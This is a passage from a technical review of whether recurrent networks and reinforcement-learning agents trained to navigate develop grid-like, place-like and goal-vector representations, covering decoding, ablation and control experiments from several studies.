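A more basic objection is that the grid-like units of Banino and colleagues may not form lattices at all. Sorscher and colleagues compared them with maps of low-pass filtered noise, which are made by assigning a random value to every spot on the floor and then blurring the result into smooth patches. The units in the 2018 network did not have higher gridness scores than these maps. Schaeffer and colleagues trace the finding to two earlier papers by Sorscher's group, from 2019 and 2020.

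Banino and colleagues' own control moved each map's patches to random positions, and by that comparison far more units passed than chance would predict. The two controls probably give different results because randomly placed patches can bunch together or leave large gaps, whereas blurring tends to produce patches of similar size and more even spacing. When only a few such patches fit into an arena, some arrangements will look six-fold symmetric by chance.

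If blurred noise is the right comparison, the 25.2% of units that passed cannot be taken as a count of grid cells. This would not affect the network's accuracy in tracking position, which Banino and colleagues measured from its outputs.

Sorscher and colleagues found a limit to that accuracy. When they removed a wall of the training arena and let the simulated animal walk on, the activity of the network's units usually froze at the values it had reached at the boundary, whereas a system that simply added up movements would have kept updating. In their own networks, they found that a mild penalty on large recurrent weights let tracking continue well beyond the walls. A different constraint, requiring non-negative activity, made the lattices more regular at every strength of this penalty.

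### What path integration adds

Path integration may still explain why all the lattices in a real grid module have the same orientation. Dorrell and Whittington review models optimised only to encode position efficiently. Some of these develop triangular lattices, but the lattices fall into two groups, rotated by about 30 degrees relative to each other. When models also have to path integrate, their lattices share one orientation, as in real modules.

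A model develops one module or several depending on how its objective rewards telling positions apart. Objectives that Dorrell and Whittington call functionally linear keep rewarding larger differences between two activity patterns even when the patterns are already easy to distinguish. Their alternative measures the remaining confusion between two positions as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two activity patterns and σ sets how much separation is enough. With σ = 1, increasing d from 1 to 2 reduces the confusion from 0.61 to 0.14, whereas increasing d from 3 to 4 reduces it by only about 0.01. This objective therefore mainly rewards separating positions that are still confused.

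Their account gives four outcomes for models with non-negative, limited activity and too few units to assign each position its own:

| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Cells active in several irregularly placed regions | Several grid modules |

Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several grid modules emerge as the best solution. One is their own and the other is from Schaeffer's group, so that group is not arguing that trained networks cannot produce grids. Schaeffer and colleagues report that they used no place-cell targets and trained their model to path integrate while spreading apart its activity patterns for different positions.

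Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, removed position from the training objective. Their network of 2,048 units had to predict its next sensory observation from a noisy, partly masked version of the current one, together with its turn and speed. Each unit's outgoing weights were either all positive or all negative, a restriction based on real neurons and called Dale's law. After training, 58 units passed a gridness threshold of 0.3, and 307 were place-like. When the researchers lifted this restriction, the number of grid-like units among those without direct sensory input fell to 3.

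Place-like units emerged much more consistently than grid-like ones. Over ten runs with different random starting points, the network developed an average of 299 place-like units (standard deviation 5) and 30 grid-like units (standard deviation 19). Wang and colleagues also report that both types coexist across 1,000 training configurations, but they lowered the gridness threshold to 0.1 for that test. A threshold that low makes it hard to rule out patterns no more regular than blurred noise.

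Part of the complaint about targets doesn't apply to this model, because nobody supplied it with place cells or coordinates. The researchers did give the sensory observations spatial structure by making them similar at nearby positions. Both types of unit emerged even without movement input, presumably because the network could infer movement from changes in its observations. Wang and colleagues suggest that the place-like units help correct corrupted observations while the grid-like units update the network's location. Removing each type in turn could test this.

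### Removing the grid-like units

Banino and colleagues' grid-like units come after the LSTM, which adds up movements. In Sorscher and colleagues' simpler design, the grid-like units are in the recurrent layer, so they could help add up movements. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells are responsible for path integration*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) tested this by removing units from a network of that design.

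The network had 4,096 recurrent units and centre-surround place-cell targets. The researchers trained it in three environments of the same shape, randomly rearranging the place-cell centres for each. They sorted the recurrent units into 18 clusters. Three of these clusters, with 604 units in total, jointly represented position on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A position on a torus has two coordinates, each of which returns to its starting value after a certain distance. Most of these "toroidal" units were band-like, meaning they were active in parallel stripes across the floor.

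For comparison, Schøyen and colleagues selected the 604 most grid-like units, ranked by their combined gridness scores across the three environments. Only 56 of these were also among the units that formed the torus, whereas two random sets of this size would share about 89.

The researchers silenced units, ten at a time, by setting all their incoming weights to zero. They measured the network's position error after 20 time steps and repeated each experiment 30 times. Silencing high-gridness units raised the error about as much as silencing random units, while silencing toroidal units raised it faster. The torus was still recognisable with 50 toroidal units silenced, but it broke down with 200 silenced, less than 5% of the network. By then the network had almost completely lost its ability to path integrate.

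The high-gridness units may still do something useful. Removing 200 of them would eliminate about 19 toroidal units on average, compared with about 29 for 200 random units. If the damage was similar in both cases, the high-gridness units may contribute in another way. Damage to the process that adds up movements should make the error grow with each step, but when Schøyen and colleagues removed grid-like units, the error stayed almost flat over time. They suggest that these units help convert the network's position estimate into place-cell activity, which would give them a similar role to the grid-like units of Banino and colleagues.

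The experiment may understate the contribution of the grid-like units, because other units could have compensated for the missing ones. Besides the toroidal units, two small clusters of units that resembled border cells also affected the error substantially. Schøyen and colleagues used the same settings as Sorscher and colleagues, and they acknowledge that the patterns they studied appear in only a small range of settings.

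Dorrell and Whittington recount Chu and colleagues' explanation of why band-like units would handle self-location. In this explanation, the network splits movement across the floor into two one-dimensional problems. Along a direction u, it has to update only one number, s′ = s + v·u Δt, where v is the velocity and Δt the length of a time step. A unit that tracks s and ignores movement at right angles to u will be active in stripes. Two such coordinates are enough to specify a position, up to the distance at which each repeats. The network then combines stripes into a lattice because its place-cell targets favour one.

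In a rat, the joint activity of the grid cells in a module forms a torus. In this network, the joint activity of the toroidal units also formed a torus in all three environments, whereas that of the high-gridness units formed no simple shape. Selecting units by how closely their individual maps resembled those of grid cells would have missed most of the units that behaved like grid cells as a group. A single unit's activity map shows where the unit is active, but its resemblance to a brain cell's map does not establish what the unit does.

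The pruning result also does not show that grid cells are unimportant in animals. Dorrell and Whittington cite an experiment in which removing a type of receptor from part of the brain disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration but spared other spatial cells. They also describe cells that respond to both a lattice of positions and a particular heading. In hand-built models, these cells shift the activity of the grid cells in the direction of movement, and measured connections in the brain match this arrangement. Dorrell and Whittington know of no trained network that path integrates this way. Sorscher and colleagues are more cautious about the animal evidence because grid cells are difficult to separate cleanly from the rest of the region that contains them. If Dorrell and Whittington are right, grid cells and the grid-like units of a trained network have similar activity maps but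 different functions.

### Tracking position with border-like and place-like units

Another network locates itself without grid-like units. In *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network in six environments of different shapes. The network received its velocity and a signal identifying the environment, but no starting position, so it had to infer its position as it moved.

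The researchers did not give the output units any target activity. They computed a position from whatever the units did, using a fixed decoder. First they assigned each output unit i a centre μᵢ, the average of all visited positions weighted by the unit's activity pᵢ. The position estimate was then the average of the centres, weighted by current activity:

x̂ = Σᵢ pᵢμᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢ

For example, if only two units are active and one is three times as active as the other, the estimate lies a quarter of the way from the more active unit's centre to the less active one's. Training reduced both the squared error of this estimate and a penalty on activity in the recurrent layer.

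The network learned to path integrate. Its output units became place-like, as expected with a decoder that works best when each unit is active around one centre. The decoder did not act directly on the recurrent units, yet most of those with clear spatial activity became border-like and none became grid-like. Because the network was not given a starting position, it probably had to rely on walls to locate itself. The centres of the place-like units did, however, cluster at the points of a triangular lattice.

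This result complicates Dorrell and Whittington's conclusion that grids emerge robustly when a network has to path integrate, encode position and keep its activity low and non-negative. Pettersen and colleagues imposed versions of all these requirements and found no grid-like units. This may be because the network had enough units to cover each arena with place-like activity, in which case Dorrell and Whittington would expect place cells to be the better code.

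### Whether a grid code helps a policy

Even if grid-like units do not compute an agent's position, they could be a good way to present it to the policy. *EDEN* (Walczak, Aalishah and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training simulated robots to reach a goal by reinforcement learning. Its 72 artificial grid cells came from a formula rather than from training. For each cell, the formula added three cosine waves in different directions and set negative values to zero. The cells had various spacings, shifts and orientations. The policy received their activities and the robot's heading and current velocity.

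The robots started at random positions and had to reach a fixed goal, either in an open room or in one where a wall blocked the way. With grid input, they succeeded in 99% of trials in the open rooms and more than 94% in the rooms with a wall. For comparison, the researchers trained other policies on raw coordinates, on camera images, and on the output of an object detector for the goal.

The comparison with raw coordinates is the most informative because both inputs came from the robot's true position. In the complex room of the simpler simulator, the policy that received coordinates never reached the goal in 1,000 test episodes. It had all the position information it needed, so it must have failed because that information was too hard to use within the available training. A route around a wall requires sharp turns at particular places. Seventy-two numbers that rise and fall across the room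 may make those turns easier to learn than two coordinates that vary smoothly from wall to wall.

The advantage was smaller in the more realistic simulator, where every policy also received laser distance measurements. The policy with the object detector learned fastest and most steadily, but the policy with grid input reached a comparable success rate after a million training steps.

These comparisons do not show that the lattice itself helped, because the policies' inputs also differed in size. The grid and heading input contained 74 numbers, while the position and heading input contained 4. To isolate the effect of the lattice, Walczak and colleagues would need to compare it with another code of the same size, such as 72 place-like units with active regions of different widths.

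## Position and heading signals in agents trained by reward without position labels

Unlike most of the networks described so far, an agent trained only by reward receives no corrections to its position estimates. It might still develop a position signal if doing so helps it collect reward, or it might use a simpler strategy, such as heading for a landmark or following a wall.

### Foraging agents and their position labels

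The foraging agent of Simmons-Edler and colleagues looks like a good place to search for such a signal. Every episode starts it in the middle of a new arena, with food, water and obstacles in new places and predators that chase it on sight. Besides the few squares around it, the agent receives its levels of health, food, drink and energy and a list of the items it carries. Its reward at each step is

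R = 0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

so it earns 0.5 when all four levels are above 5, and each level below 5 costs it 0.2. Nothing in the formula refers to position. The network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, with 512 units.

The researchers fitted a separate linear decoder for each time offset. From the hidden state at a single moment, the decoders recovered the agent's position relative to its starting point as far as 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, with smaller errors than the baseline. One decoder worked across many arenas, so it did not rely on any one arena's landmarks. This was possible because all the arenas had the same size and orientation. Decoders for egocentric position did no better than chance.

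The position signal, however, came from an extra training objective, called an auxiliary task, rather than from reward. Simmons-Edler and colleagues had also trained these networks to output their coordinates relative to the start, penalising the squared error. When they removed this task, decoding accuracy fell to chance. The agents then did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, and their movement patterns changed little. The researchers suggest that the reward objective alone did not lead the network to encode position. The decodable part of the agents' spatial memory thus depended on position labels, as in the supervised grid network, although the paper presents that memory as emergent.

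The labels may also explain why only allocentric position could be decoded, since they were in allocentric coordinates. Converting these to egocentric coordinates requires combining them with the agent's heading. If a place lies Δx east and Δy north of an agent with heading ψ, its distance straight ahead is Δx cos ψ + Δy sin ψ. A linear decoder cannot multiply a coordinate by a heading signal, so it would fail even if the network encoded both. The chance-level result therefore shows that egocentric position could not be read out linearly, but the network may still have held the information needed to compute it.

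### What a decoded future position says about planning

Decoding an agent's future position from its hidden state does not by itself show that the agent has a plan, because its present position and direction of travel already allow some prediction. An agent 40 squares east of the centre of a 96-square arena has about eight squares left before the edge, so it will probably be further west before long, whether or not it has settled on a destination. Habitual routes make its future position even more predictable. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared their decoders with a baseline built from average displacement, which does not account for the agent's position, heading or habitual routes. A more demanding test would give a rival decoder the agent's true position, heading and recent path, and check whether the hidden state predicts future position any better.

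The agents' behaviour also suggests that memory influenced where they went. The researchers analysed 7,978 occasions on which an agent returned to one food patch rather than another, using what had happened at each patch earlier in the episode. Agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, their food. They slightly avoided patches where they had met more predators. Recency was the strongest factor, but a recently visited patch is often nearby, and the analysis had no separate term for distance. It also did not link the choices to the decoded future positions.

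An older experiment shows that the position decoded from an agent's network can be ahead of the agent's actual position even when the agent has nothing to plan. Jude and Hennig (2020), in *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks*, used a T-shaped maze whose two arms lead back to the start. An LSTM with 380 units received the colours of the walls in four directions and, halfway up the stem, a tone that indicated left or right. It received no information about the agent's location or movement. In the first phase, a program moved the agent around the maze, and the network learned only to predict the next wall colours. Many of its units came to respond like place cells.

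Jude and Hennig trained a decoder to predict the agent's next location from the LSTM's activity. They then stopped the agent at the junction and kept feeding the network the same view. The decoded position still moved down the arm that the tone had indicated and back to the start. The agent had not yet chosen a move or received a reward. The network had learned a sequence of views, and its activity continued through it.

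In the second phase, the agent chose its own turns and found rewards on the arm that matched the tone. Jude and Hennig kept the colour-prediction objective and added Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the future reward of each available action. With the agent stopped at the junction, the decoded position now ran down the correct arm, jumped to the other one, and later returned to the correct arm. Recordings from rats at choice points show similar sweeps. Jude and Hennig did not test whether altering the sweeps would change the agent's choice, so it is unclear whether the agent was using them to weigh its options. Networks trained by Q-learning alone showed no sweeps and also learned to choose perfectly, though they needed more than twice as many runs through the maze.

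### Stopping at an unmarked place

An agent trained only by reward can develop a position signal if it needs one to earn the reward. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, built such a task on a straight track 200 units long. At each step the agent chooses to go or to stop, and each "go" moves it forward by a random amount. Stopping in a reward zone between 95 and 105 earns 20 points, and an unnecessary stop loses 0.2. The network receives its latest speed and signals that indicate when it is in one of the dark boxes at the ends of the track and when it has just received a reward. On half the trials, a cue switches on while the agent is inside the zone. The training objective does not use the agent's coordinates.

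On cued trials, the agent behaves the same whether it stops when the cue comes on or adds up its speeds and stops at the distance where it has found reward before. Removing the cue distinguishes these strategies. The trained agents still stopped in the zone without the cue, which an agent relying on it would have no reason to do.

The agents might have been counting steps, which would work as long as their average speed stayed the same. Hawes and Nolan therefore tested them at half and double the training speeds. An agent counting steps from the edge of the first box, at position 30, would stop near 65 at half speed and near 170 at double speed. The agents still stopped at the reward zone, so they must have been integrating speed.

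The researchers looked for the location signal with principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of units that account for most of the variation in activity. In their main network, which had 512 recurrent units without gates, the first two components traced a loop that corresponded to positions along the track. A decoder that looked up the most similar recorded states could recover the agent's location from these two components. The loop was much the same on cued and uncued trials, so the network kept track of its location even when the cue made that unnecessary. Few of the contributing units were place-like, and most became steadily more or less active towards the reward zone.

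Hawes and Nolan then held the two components at values that normally correspond to a chosen place while the agent moved along the track. When that place was far from the reward zone, the agent never stopped. When the place was in the zone or just before it, the agent stopped all along the track. Even on cued trials, the cue triggered stops only if the chosen place was close to the zone. The trained network therefore acted on the cue only when its internal location roughly agreed with it, rather than switching between a cue strategy and a path-integration strategy.

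This is much better evidence than decoding alone that a network uses its position signal. But because the reward zone never moved, "95 units from the start" and "at the place to stop" always coincided, and the two components could represent either. The researchers also trained an agent on a two-dimensional maze with five reward zones, each indicated by a different context signal. Comparing contexts could have separated location from distance to the goal, but they analysed the agent in only one.

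Hawes and Nolan trained 162 networks, using three random initializations for each of 54 designs, and only about half reached more than 95% of the available reward. Clamping had similar effects across 92 successful networks.

The location signal also needed continual correction. The researchers split the network's recurrent weights into 512 simple patterns of connection, ordered by strength. The two strongest carried the location estimate. A sudden change of speed pushed this estimate off course, and the many weaker patterns corrected it on the next step. With only the five strongest patterns, the agent still collected over 75% of the reward at its training speeds. At half speed, however, it earned no reward on uncued trials even with 128 patterns.

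### Faint maps in a water maze

In the Morris water maze, a standard test of spatial memory, a rodent swims in a pool until it finds a hidden platform. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a square version, 300 units on a side, with a 20-unit platform always in the south-east corner. The agent has 12 sight lines across a field of view of about 57 degrees, and each returns the colour and distance of the wall it meets. The agent can turn, move forward or do nothing, and is rewarded only for reaching the platform. Its network has a 16-unit GRU that feeds separate layers for the policy and the value function.

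Liu and Borisyuk mapped the activity of units in the first policy layer against position and heading and scored how coherent each map was, rather than fitting a decoder. In their main version of the maze, where the only landmark was a small poster on the north wall, units in agents trained by reward alone had some of the least coherent position maps.

Auxiliary tasks, especially those with spatial labels, strengthened the maps. Agents also trained to identify which quarter of the maze they were in developed the clearest position maps. Tasks about heading, such as identifying the wall the agent was facing, produced the clearest heading maps. Small extra rewards for exploring or for being near the platform did not improve heading maps. These rewards encourage the agent to move differently without giving the network its heading.

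Agents with stronger heading scores took direct routes more often. The link with position scores was weaker, perhaps because the platform never moved and an agent could do well by heading south-east. These are correlations across agents trained in different ways, and an auxiliary task could have improved the maps and the routes separately. The maps also depend on the paths the agents take. An agent that always circles the maze in the same direction faces the same way along each wall, so a unit that responds only to heading will seem to respond to position.

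The agents' routes depended on the available cues. When each wall had its own colour, nearly all agents learned to go straight to the platform. When all four walls looked the same, the agents could not tell the corners apart and tried them in turn. About a quarter of these trips looked direct, as expected by chance, because even an agent with a better memory could not have known which corner to try first.

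### Place-like units from regular routes

Reward can produce clearer place-like units in a network whose design encourages them. Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025), in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, trained an agent to find an invisible reward in a maze of 19 by 19 tiles with uniform textures and fixed walls. A vision network, trained beforehand and then frozen, feeds 16 feature detectors that are active only about 2.5% of the time. Each detector sends a pulse down its own chain of units:

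x′ = Sx + Ju

Here x is the activity along the chain and u is the detector's output. J writes that output into the first eight units, and S moves all activity one place along at each step. With 71 units in each chain, the network has a record of which features it detected, and when, over roughly the last 70 steps. The chains are fixed, and reward trains only the connections into the detectors and the layers that read the chains.

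No part of a chain calculates a position, but this agent's habits of movement help to create a place signal. If the agent usually takes the same route after passing a certain landmark, it will be in about the same place 20 steps later, and a unit about 20 units along the chain will look place-like. Lin and colleagues note that units late in a chain are informative only if the policy settles into consistent paths.

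Later computation depended on units with spatial activity. Lin and colleagues shuffled the output weights of the 32 units whose activity was most informative about location in the layer that reads the chains. The average path grew from 1,065 to 2,794 frames, and the success rate fell by about 5%. Shuffling the output weights of the 32 least informative units did not worsen performance.

Good navigation did not require place-like units, however. When the researchers replaced the chains with an LSTM and let the detectors respond freely, the agent succeeded in 93% of episodes, compared with 86% for the agent with chains and sparse input. The LSTM's units had no compact preferred regions. Lin and colleagues suggest that this agent relied more on visual search. The agent's position might still have been decodable from the combined activity of the LSTM's units.

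### When the view gives the position away

In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained agents in three-dimensional mazes with distinctive textures. The agents received colour images of 84 by 84 pixels. When an agent reached the goal, it reappeared somewhere else and had to find its way back. The researchers used a linear decoder to predict which cell the agent was in, out of 50 in a small maze or 135 in a large one.

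| Agent | Small maze, fixed goal | Small maze, new goal each episode | Large maze, new goal each episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, reward only | 64.3% | 51.8% | 30.0% |
| LSTM, reward only | 88.6% | 51.1% | 33.4% |
| Two LSTMs, extra inputs, depth prediction | 95.4% | 85.5% | 72.4% |

Guessing among 50 equally common cells would be right 2% of the time. The agent without memory did far better, so the current image contained much of the position information. The reward-only LSTM did better than the agent without memory when the goal was fixed, but had almost no advantage when the goal changed between episodes.

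The third agent also had to predict the distance to the surfaces in front of it, a task that needs no position labels. This agent also received its velocity, last action and last reward, and had a second LSTM, so the improvement cannot all be credited to depth prediction. Another version had to recognise when it had returned to an earlier location. The researchers computed the labels for this task by adding up the agent's velocity, so the labels indirectly contain position information. In the large maze with changing goals, that version reached a decoding accuracy of 81.5%, but it collected slightly less reward than the version trained on depth alone.

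Mirowski and colleagues observed that agents whose position could be decoded more accurately tended to score higher, except in a maze shaped like the letter I. In that maze, the decoder was right 87.8% of the time for the reward-only LSTM and 62.3% of the time for the agent with depth prediction, but the agent with depth prediction scored higher. Opposite ends of the maze look nearly identical, and the same series of turns leads to diagonally opposite arms. In a related agent that also scored well, they found similar LSTM activity on trips to diagonally opposite arms. An agent that can reuse the same turns has little need to distinguish the two places.

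### What decides whether a position signal appears

Whether an agent has to hold its position in memory depends on the available cues. In Mirowski and colleagues' textured mazes, an image often identifies the place, so a decoder can succeed even on a network with no memory. On Hawes and Nolan's uncued trials, an agent can only know its location by integrating speed. Blind agents that navigate houses are of interest because they, too, cannot recognise a place by sight.

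Auxiliary objectives matter most when earning reward depends little on representing position precisely. Position labels had the most direct effect, and removing them from the foraging agent's training eliminated the decodable position signal. But Jude and Hennig's colour-prediction task shows that labels are not essential. To predict the next view in a maze with repeated sequences, a network has to distinguish points along the route, which is most of what a place signal requires.

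The effect of a changing layout is harder to isolate. When the walls stay fixed, training can build knowledge of the maze into the weights, and the agent only has to work out where in the maze it is. Lin and colleagues found that a trained agent needed about 150 million more frames of training in a new maze, compared with 50 million for a new reward location in the old one. Of the reinforcement-learning agents described here, only the foraging agents faced a new layout in every episode, and they needed position labels. But they also had to avoid predators and maintain four bodily levels, so the changing layout may not be the reason. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) does report decoding position in new surroundings, across 60 test environments, but from a transformer, which draws on stored experience instead of carrying a hidden state forward.

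There is less evidence about heading. Liu and Borisyuk's heading maps were clearest when a training label supplied the direction, and Hawes and Nolan gave their two-dimensional agent its heading as an input. Whether a network represents space in an egocentric or allocentric frame also seems to depend on its task. In *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022) compared agents that had to reach a fixed location with agents that had to approach a visible cue, and found that both the task and the available movements influenced which frame emerged.

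## How an agent computes the distance and direction to a remembered goal

To choose a direction, an agent needs the goal's location as well as its own, preferably in a form that lets it compare the two. Banino and colleagues reused the position code for this in the grid-cell agent. The position code is the pattern of activity across the 256 units of the position-tracking network's linear layer. When the agent reaches the goal, the program saves a copy of the agent's position code as the goal code. The policy network receives the goal code at every later step, along with the agent's current position code.

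The policy network therefore has the agent's current location and the goal's location, each as a list of 256 numbers. The researchers expected the network to learn how to compute the distance and direction to the goal from these lists, much as some neuroscientists think the brain does with grid cells. They did not program a method for doing so.

### The policy network and its inputs

The policy network is an LSTM with 256 units. At each step it receives:

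- features of the camera image, from an image-processing network of its own
- the latest reward
- the agent's previous action
- the current position code
- the goal code, or zeros if the agent has not yet reached the goal in this episode

The agent outputs probabilities for six actions, which include turning by a small amount and accelerating forwards, backwards or sideways. It also outputs a single estimate of the value of its situation. Each action's score is a weighted sum of the LSTM's activities, and a softmax turns the six scores into probabilities. The value estimate is also a weighted sum of these activities.

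Reward trains this part of the agent. The program adds up the rewards of the next n steps and uses the network's own value estimate V for everything after that:

R̂ₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

Training moves V towards this total and favours actions that lead to higher totals.

In the open arena, the goal is in a new random place in each episode. An episode lasts 5,400 steps, or about 90 seconds, and the agent earns 10 points whenever it reaches the goal. It has to search the first time, but afterwards it usually goes straight back from wherever the simulator puts it. The agent averaged 289 points per episode, or about 29 visits.

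A saved code is useful only if the same pattern keeps representing the same place. It can do so here because the artificial place cells that the position-tracking network learned to predict keep their centres throughout training. Some units in the layer respond to heading, so the goal code also partly reflects which way the agent was facing when it arrived, which doesn't help it return.

The researchers built storage for the goal's location into the agent. Agents trained by reward alone usually have to learn when to save that location and how to preserve it in a hidden state that changes at every step, but this agent does not.

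### Subtracting two repeating codes

Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008), in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*, used remainders to work out how long a range several grid modules can cover together. They modeled a module with period λ on a straight track as recording x mod λ, the remainder when the position x is divided by λ.

Suppose an agent has two modules, with periods 3 and 5, and positions are whole numbers. At position 7, the agent has remainders 1 and 2. A goal at position 11 has remainders 2 and 1. Subtracting the agent's remainders from the goal's gives 1 in the first module and −1 in the second, and −1 is the same as 4 on a cycle of 5. The displacement must therefore leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. The number 4 satisfies both conditions, so the goal is 4 steps ahead.

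For these two periods, a formula gives the answer directly from the differences δ₃ and δ₅:

d = (10δ₃ + 6δ₅) mod 15

With differences of 1 and 4, the sum in brackets is 34, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15. The formula works because 10 leaves a remainder of 1 in the first module and 0 in the second, while 6 leaves 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that if two periods share no common factor, such as 3 and 5, each pair of remainders matches exactly one number in every run of 15 whole numbers. The range grows quickly as modules are added. In an example from Fiete and colleagues, periods of 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19 distinguish 1,007,760 positions. Representing them would take only 80 units, one for each possible remainder of each period.

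Encoding direction uses up part of this range. If the agent and the goal in the first example swap places, the differences become 2 and 1, and the formula gives 11. The goal is 4 steps behind, but −4 and 11 have the same remainders because they are 15 apart. Two modules with periods 3 and 5 can distinguish forward from backward only if the goal is never more than 7 steps away, or if something else, such as the end of the track, rules out one of the answers.

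Each module can subtract without information from the others, whereas decimal subtraction sometimes requires borrowing from the next column. Combining the differences into a single distance is harder, because no module on its own shows whether a goal is near or far. For example, a remainder of 4 in the second module could mean 4, 9 or 14 steps.

### Real lattices and two dimensions

Real positions are not whole numbers, and real cells are noisy. Bush, Barry and colleagues (2015), in *Using Grid Cells for Navigation*, worked out a version of the method for these conditions. Caswell Barry, one of the neuroscientists involved, later co-led the work on the grid-cell agent. They describe each module by its phase, which is how far through a cycle it is. If Δpᵢ is the phase difference between goal and agent in a module with spacing sᵢ, the displacement d satisfies

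Δpᵢ + 2πnᵢ = 2πd / sᵢ

where nᵢ is an unknown whole number of complete cycles.

In their example the spacings are 50, 30 and 20 centimetres, and the goal is 75 centimetres away. The phase differences are half, half and three quarters of a cycle. The first module allows distances of 25, 75 or 125 centimetres, and so on. The second allows 15, 45, 75 or 105, and the third 15, 35, 55 or 75. Only 75 appears in all three lists, and the next distance that fits every module is 375. When noise prevents an exact match, the best estimate is the distance that comes closest to fitting all three modules.

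On a floor, the same calculation runs separately along two lattice axes 60 degrees apart. Bush and colleagues give the example of a goal 75 centimetres along one axis and 37.5 centimetres along the other. Allowing for the angle between the axes, the goal is about 99 centimetres away, 19 degrees from the first axis.

Several proposed circuits could compute the distance and direction to a remembered goal. In one, cells work out the current and goal positions and then compare them. In another, each "vector cell" responds to a particular set of phase differences, which requires multiplying signals from pairs of grid cells. A third circuit simulates movement away from the current position until the simulated code matches the goal's. This search takes longer for distant goals, so response times could help distinguish this circuit from the others.

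*Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments* describes a hand-built model in which one population of grid cells represents the agent's position, another represents its destination, and a decoding circuit computes the direction from the first to the second. The model's designers specified this circuit, so they know how it computes the direction. The grid-cell agent learned its weights through training, and its policy LSTM could use any of these methods or none of them.

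### A simpler way to subtract

The agent could also find the displacement without using remainders. Its arena is only 2.5 metres wide, and many units in its linear layer are not grid-like. If weighted sums of the layer's activities give the agent's coordinates, the same weights applied to the goal code give the goal's coordinates, and the policy network can subtract one set from the other.

The way the researchers trained the layer makes this plausible. If cᵢ and cⱼ are the target activities of two place cells with centres μᵢ and μⱼ and width σ, then

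log cᵢ − log cⱼ = x · (μᵢ − μⱼ) / σ² + constant

so the difference between the logarithms changes linearly with the position x. The network computes its predictions by applying a softmax to weighted sums of the linear layer's activities. The corresponding difference between its predictions is therefore a weighted sum of those activities, plus a constant. If the predictions matched the targets perfectly, the coordinates would be x = Ag + b, where g is the position code, A a table of weights and b an offset. The displacement to a goal with code g* would then be A(g* − g).

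In practice the match is only approximate, because the training loss hardly penalises errors in the tiny values predicted for distant cells. Sorscher and colleagues argue that the agent's grid-like units are no more regular than blurred noise. If so, this method would suit the agent better than modular arithmetic, because it needs no lattice. It would work less well than a repeating code over very large areas.

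### From a displacement to a turn

Suppose the policy network has computed that the goal is 3 metres east and 4 metres north of the agent. By Pythagoras' theorem, the straight-line distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres. The direction is the angle whose tangent is 4/3, which is about 53 degrees anticlockwise from east.

This direction is allocentric, so the agent has to subtract its own heading to find how far to turn. North is 90 degrees anticlockwise from east, so an agent facing north must turn by 53 − 90 = −37 degrees, or 37 degrees to the right. An agent facing east would turn 53 degrees to the left to face the same goal. Bush and colleagues note that brains would also need to convert the allocentric vector into egocentric movements.

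The agent has several sources of heading information, including the heading units in its position code and buildings on the horizon. The simulator draws these buildings as if they were infinitely far away, so they indicate direction but not distance. Removing them did not affect the agent's score, so it must have had enough heading information without them.

### Decoding the goal vector

Banino and colleagues describe the agent in their announcement as retrieving the goal code and calculating a vector to the goal. They looked for this vector by training decoders to recover the goal's distance and allocentric direction from the policy LSTM's activity.

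They recorded 200 episodes for each agent and environment, starting after the agent first reached the goal and the simulator moved the agent elsewhere. They skipped the first 8 steps to give the agent time to work out its new position, then took 4 evenly spaced samples over the next 12. These 20 steps take less than a second of simulated time.

Banino and colleagues chose this window because the agent could already know where the goal was but had not yet been able to learn the best route to it. A vector should be most useful at this point. Later in an episode, the agent might be repeating a route that worked earlier, and a decoder might pick up signals related to that route.

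The decoders used ridge regression, the method that Simmons-Edler and colleagues also used on their foraging agents. It fits a weighted sum of the activities h to the true values y by minimising

Σ (y − Wh − b)² + λ‖W‖²

The second term penalises large weights, which makes the decoder less likely to fit accidental patterns in the data. The researchers tried 30 values between 0.001 and 1,000 for the strength of the penalty, λ. They fitted decoders on 90% of the training episodes and kept the value that worked best on the other 10%.

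They then fitted the final decoder on everything after the first 21 recorded steps of each episode and tested it on the 4 early samples. This tested whether a decoder fitted to later stages of navigation also worked just after the agent's relocation. However, the training and test samples came from the same episodes and so involved the same goals.

For direction, the decoder predicted the cosine and sine of the angle, which avoid the jump from 359 degrees back to 0. For the goal 3 metres east and 4 metres north, these are 0.6 and 0.8. The reported score is the average of two correlations between predicted and true values, one for the cosine and one for the sine.

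They mainly compared the grid-cell agent with a "place-cell agent", whose policy network received the true activities of artificial place and head-direction cells for both the agent's current state and its last arrival at the goal. In a maze of several rooms, they also tested a plain agent with no position code or goal code. The table shows how much higher the correlations were for the grid-cell agent, with 95% confidence intervals.

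| Environment | Compared with | Distance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open arena | Place-cell agent | 0.17 (0.11 to 0.24) | 0.22 (0.18 to 0.26) |
| Multi-room maze | Place-cell agent | 0.44 (0.37 to 0.51) | 0.52 (0.49 to 0.56) |
| Multi-room maze | Plain agent | 0.57 (0.50 to 0.63) | 0.66 (0.62 to 0.70) |

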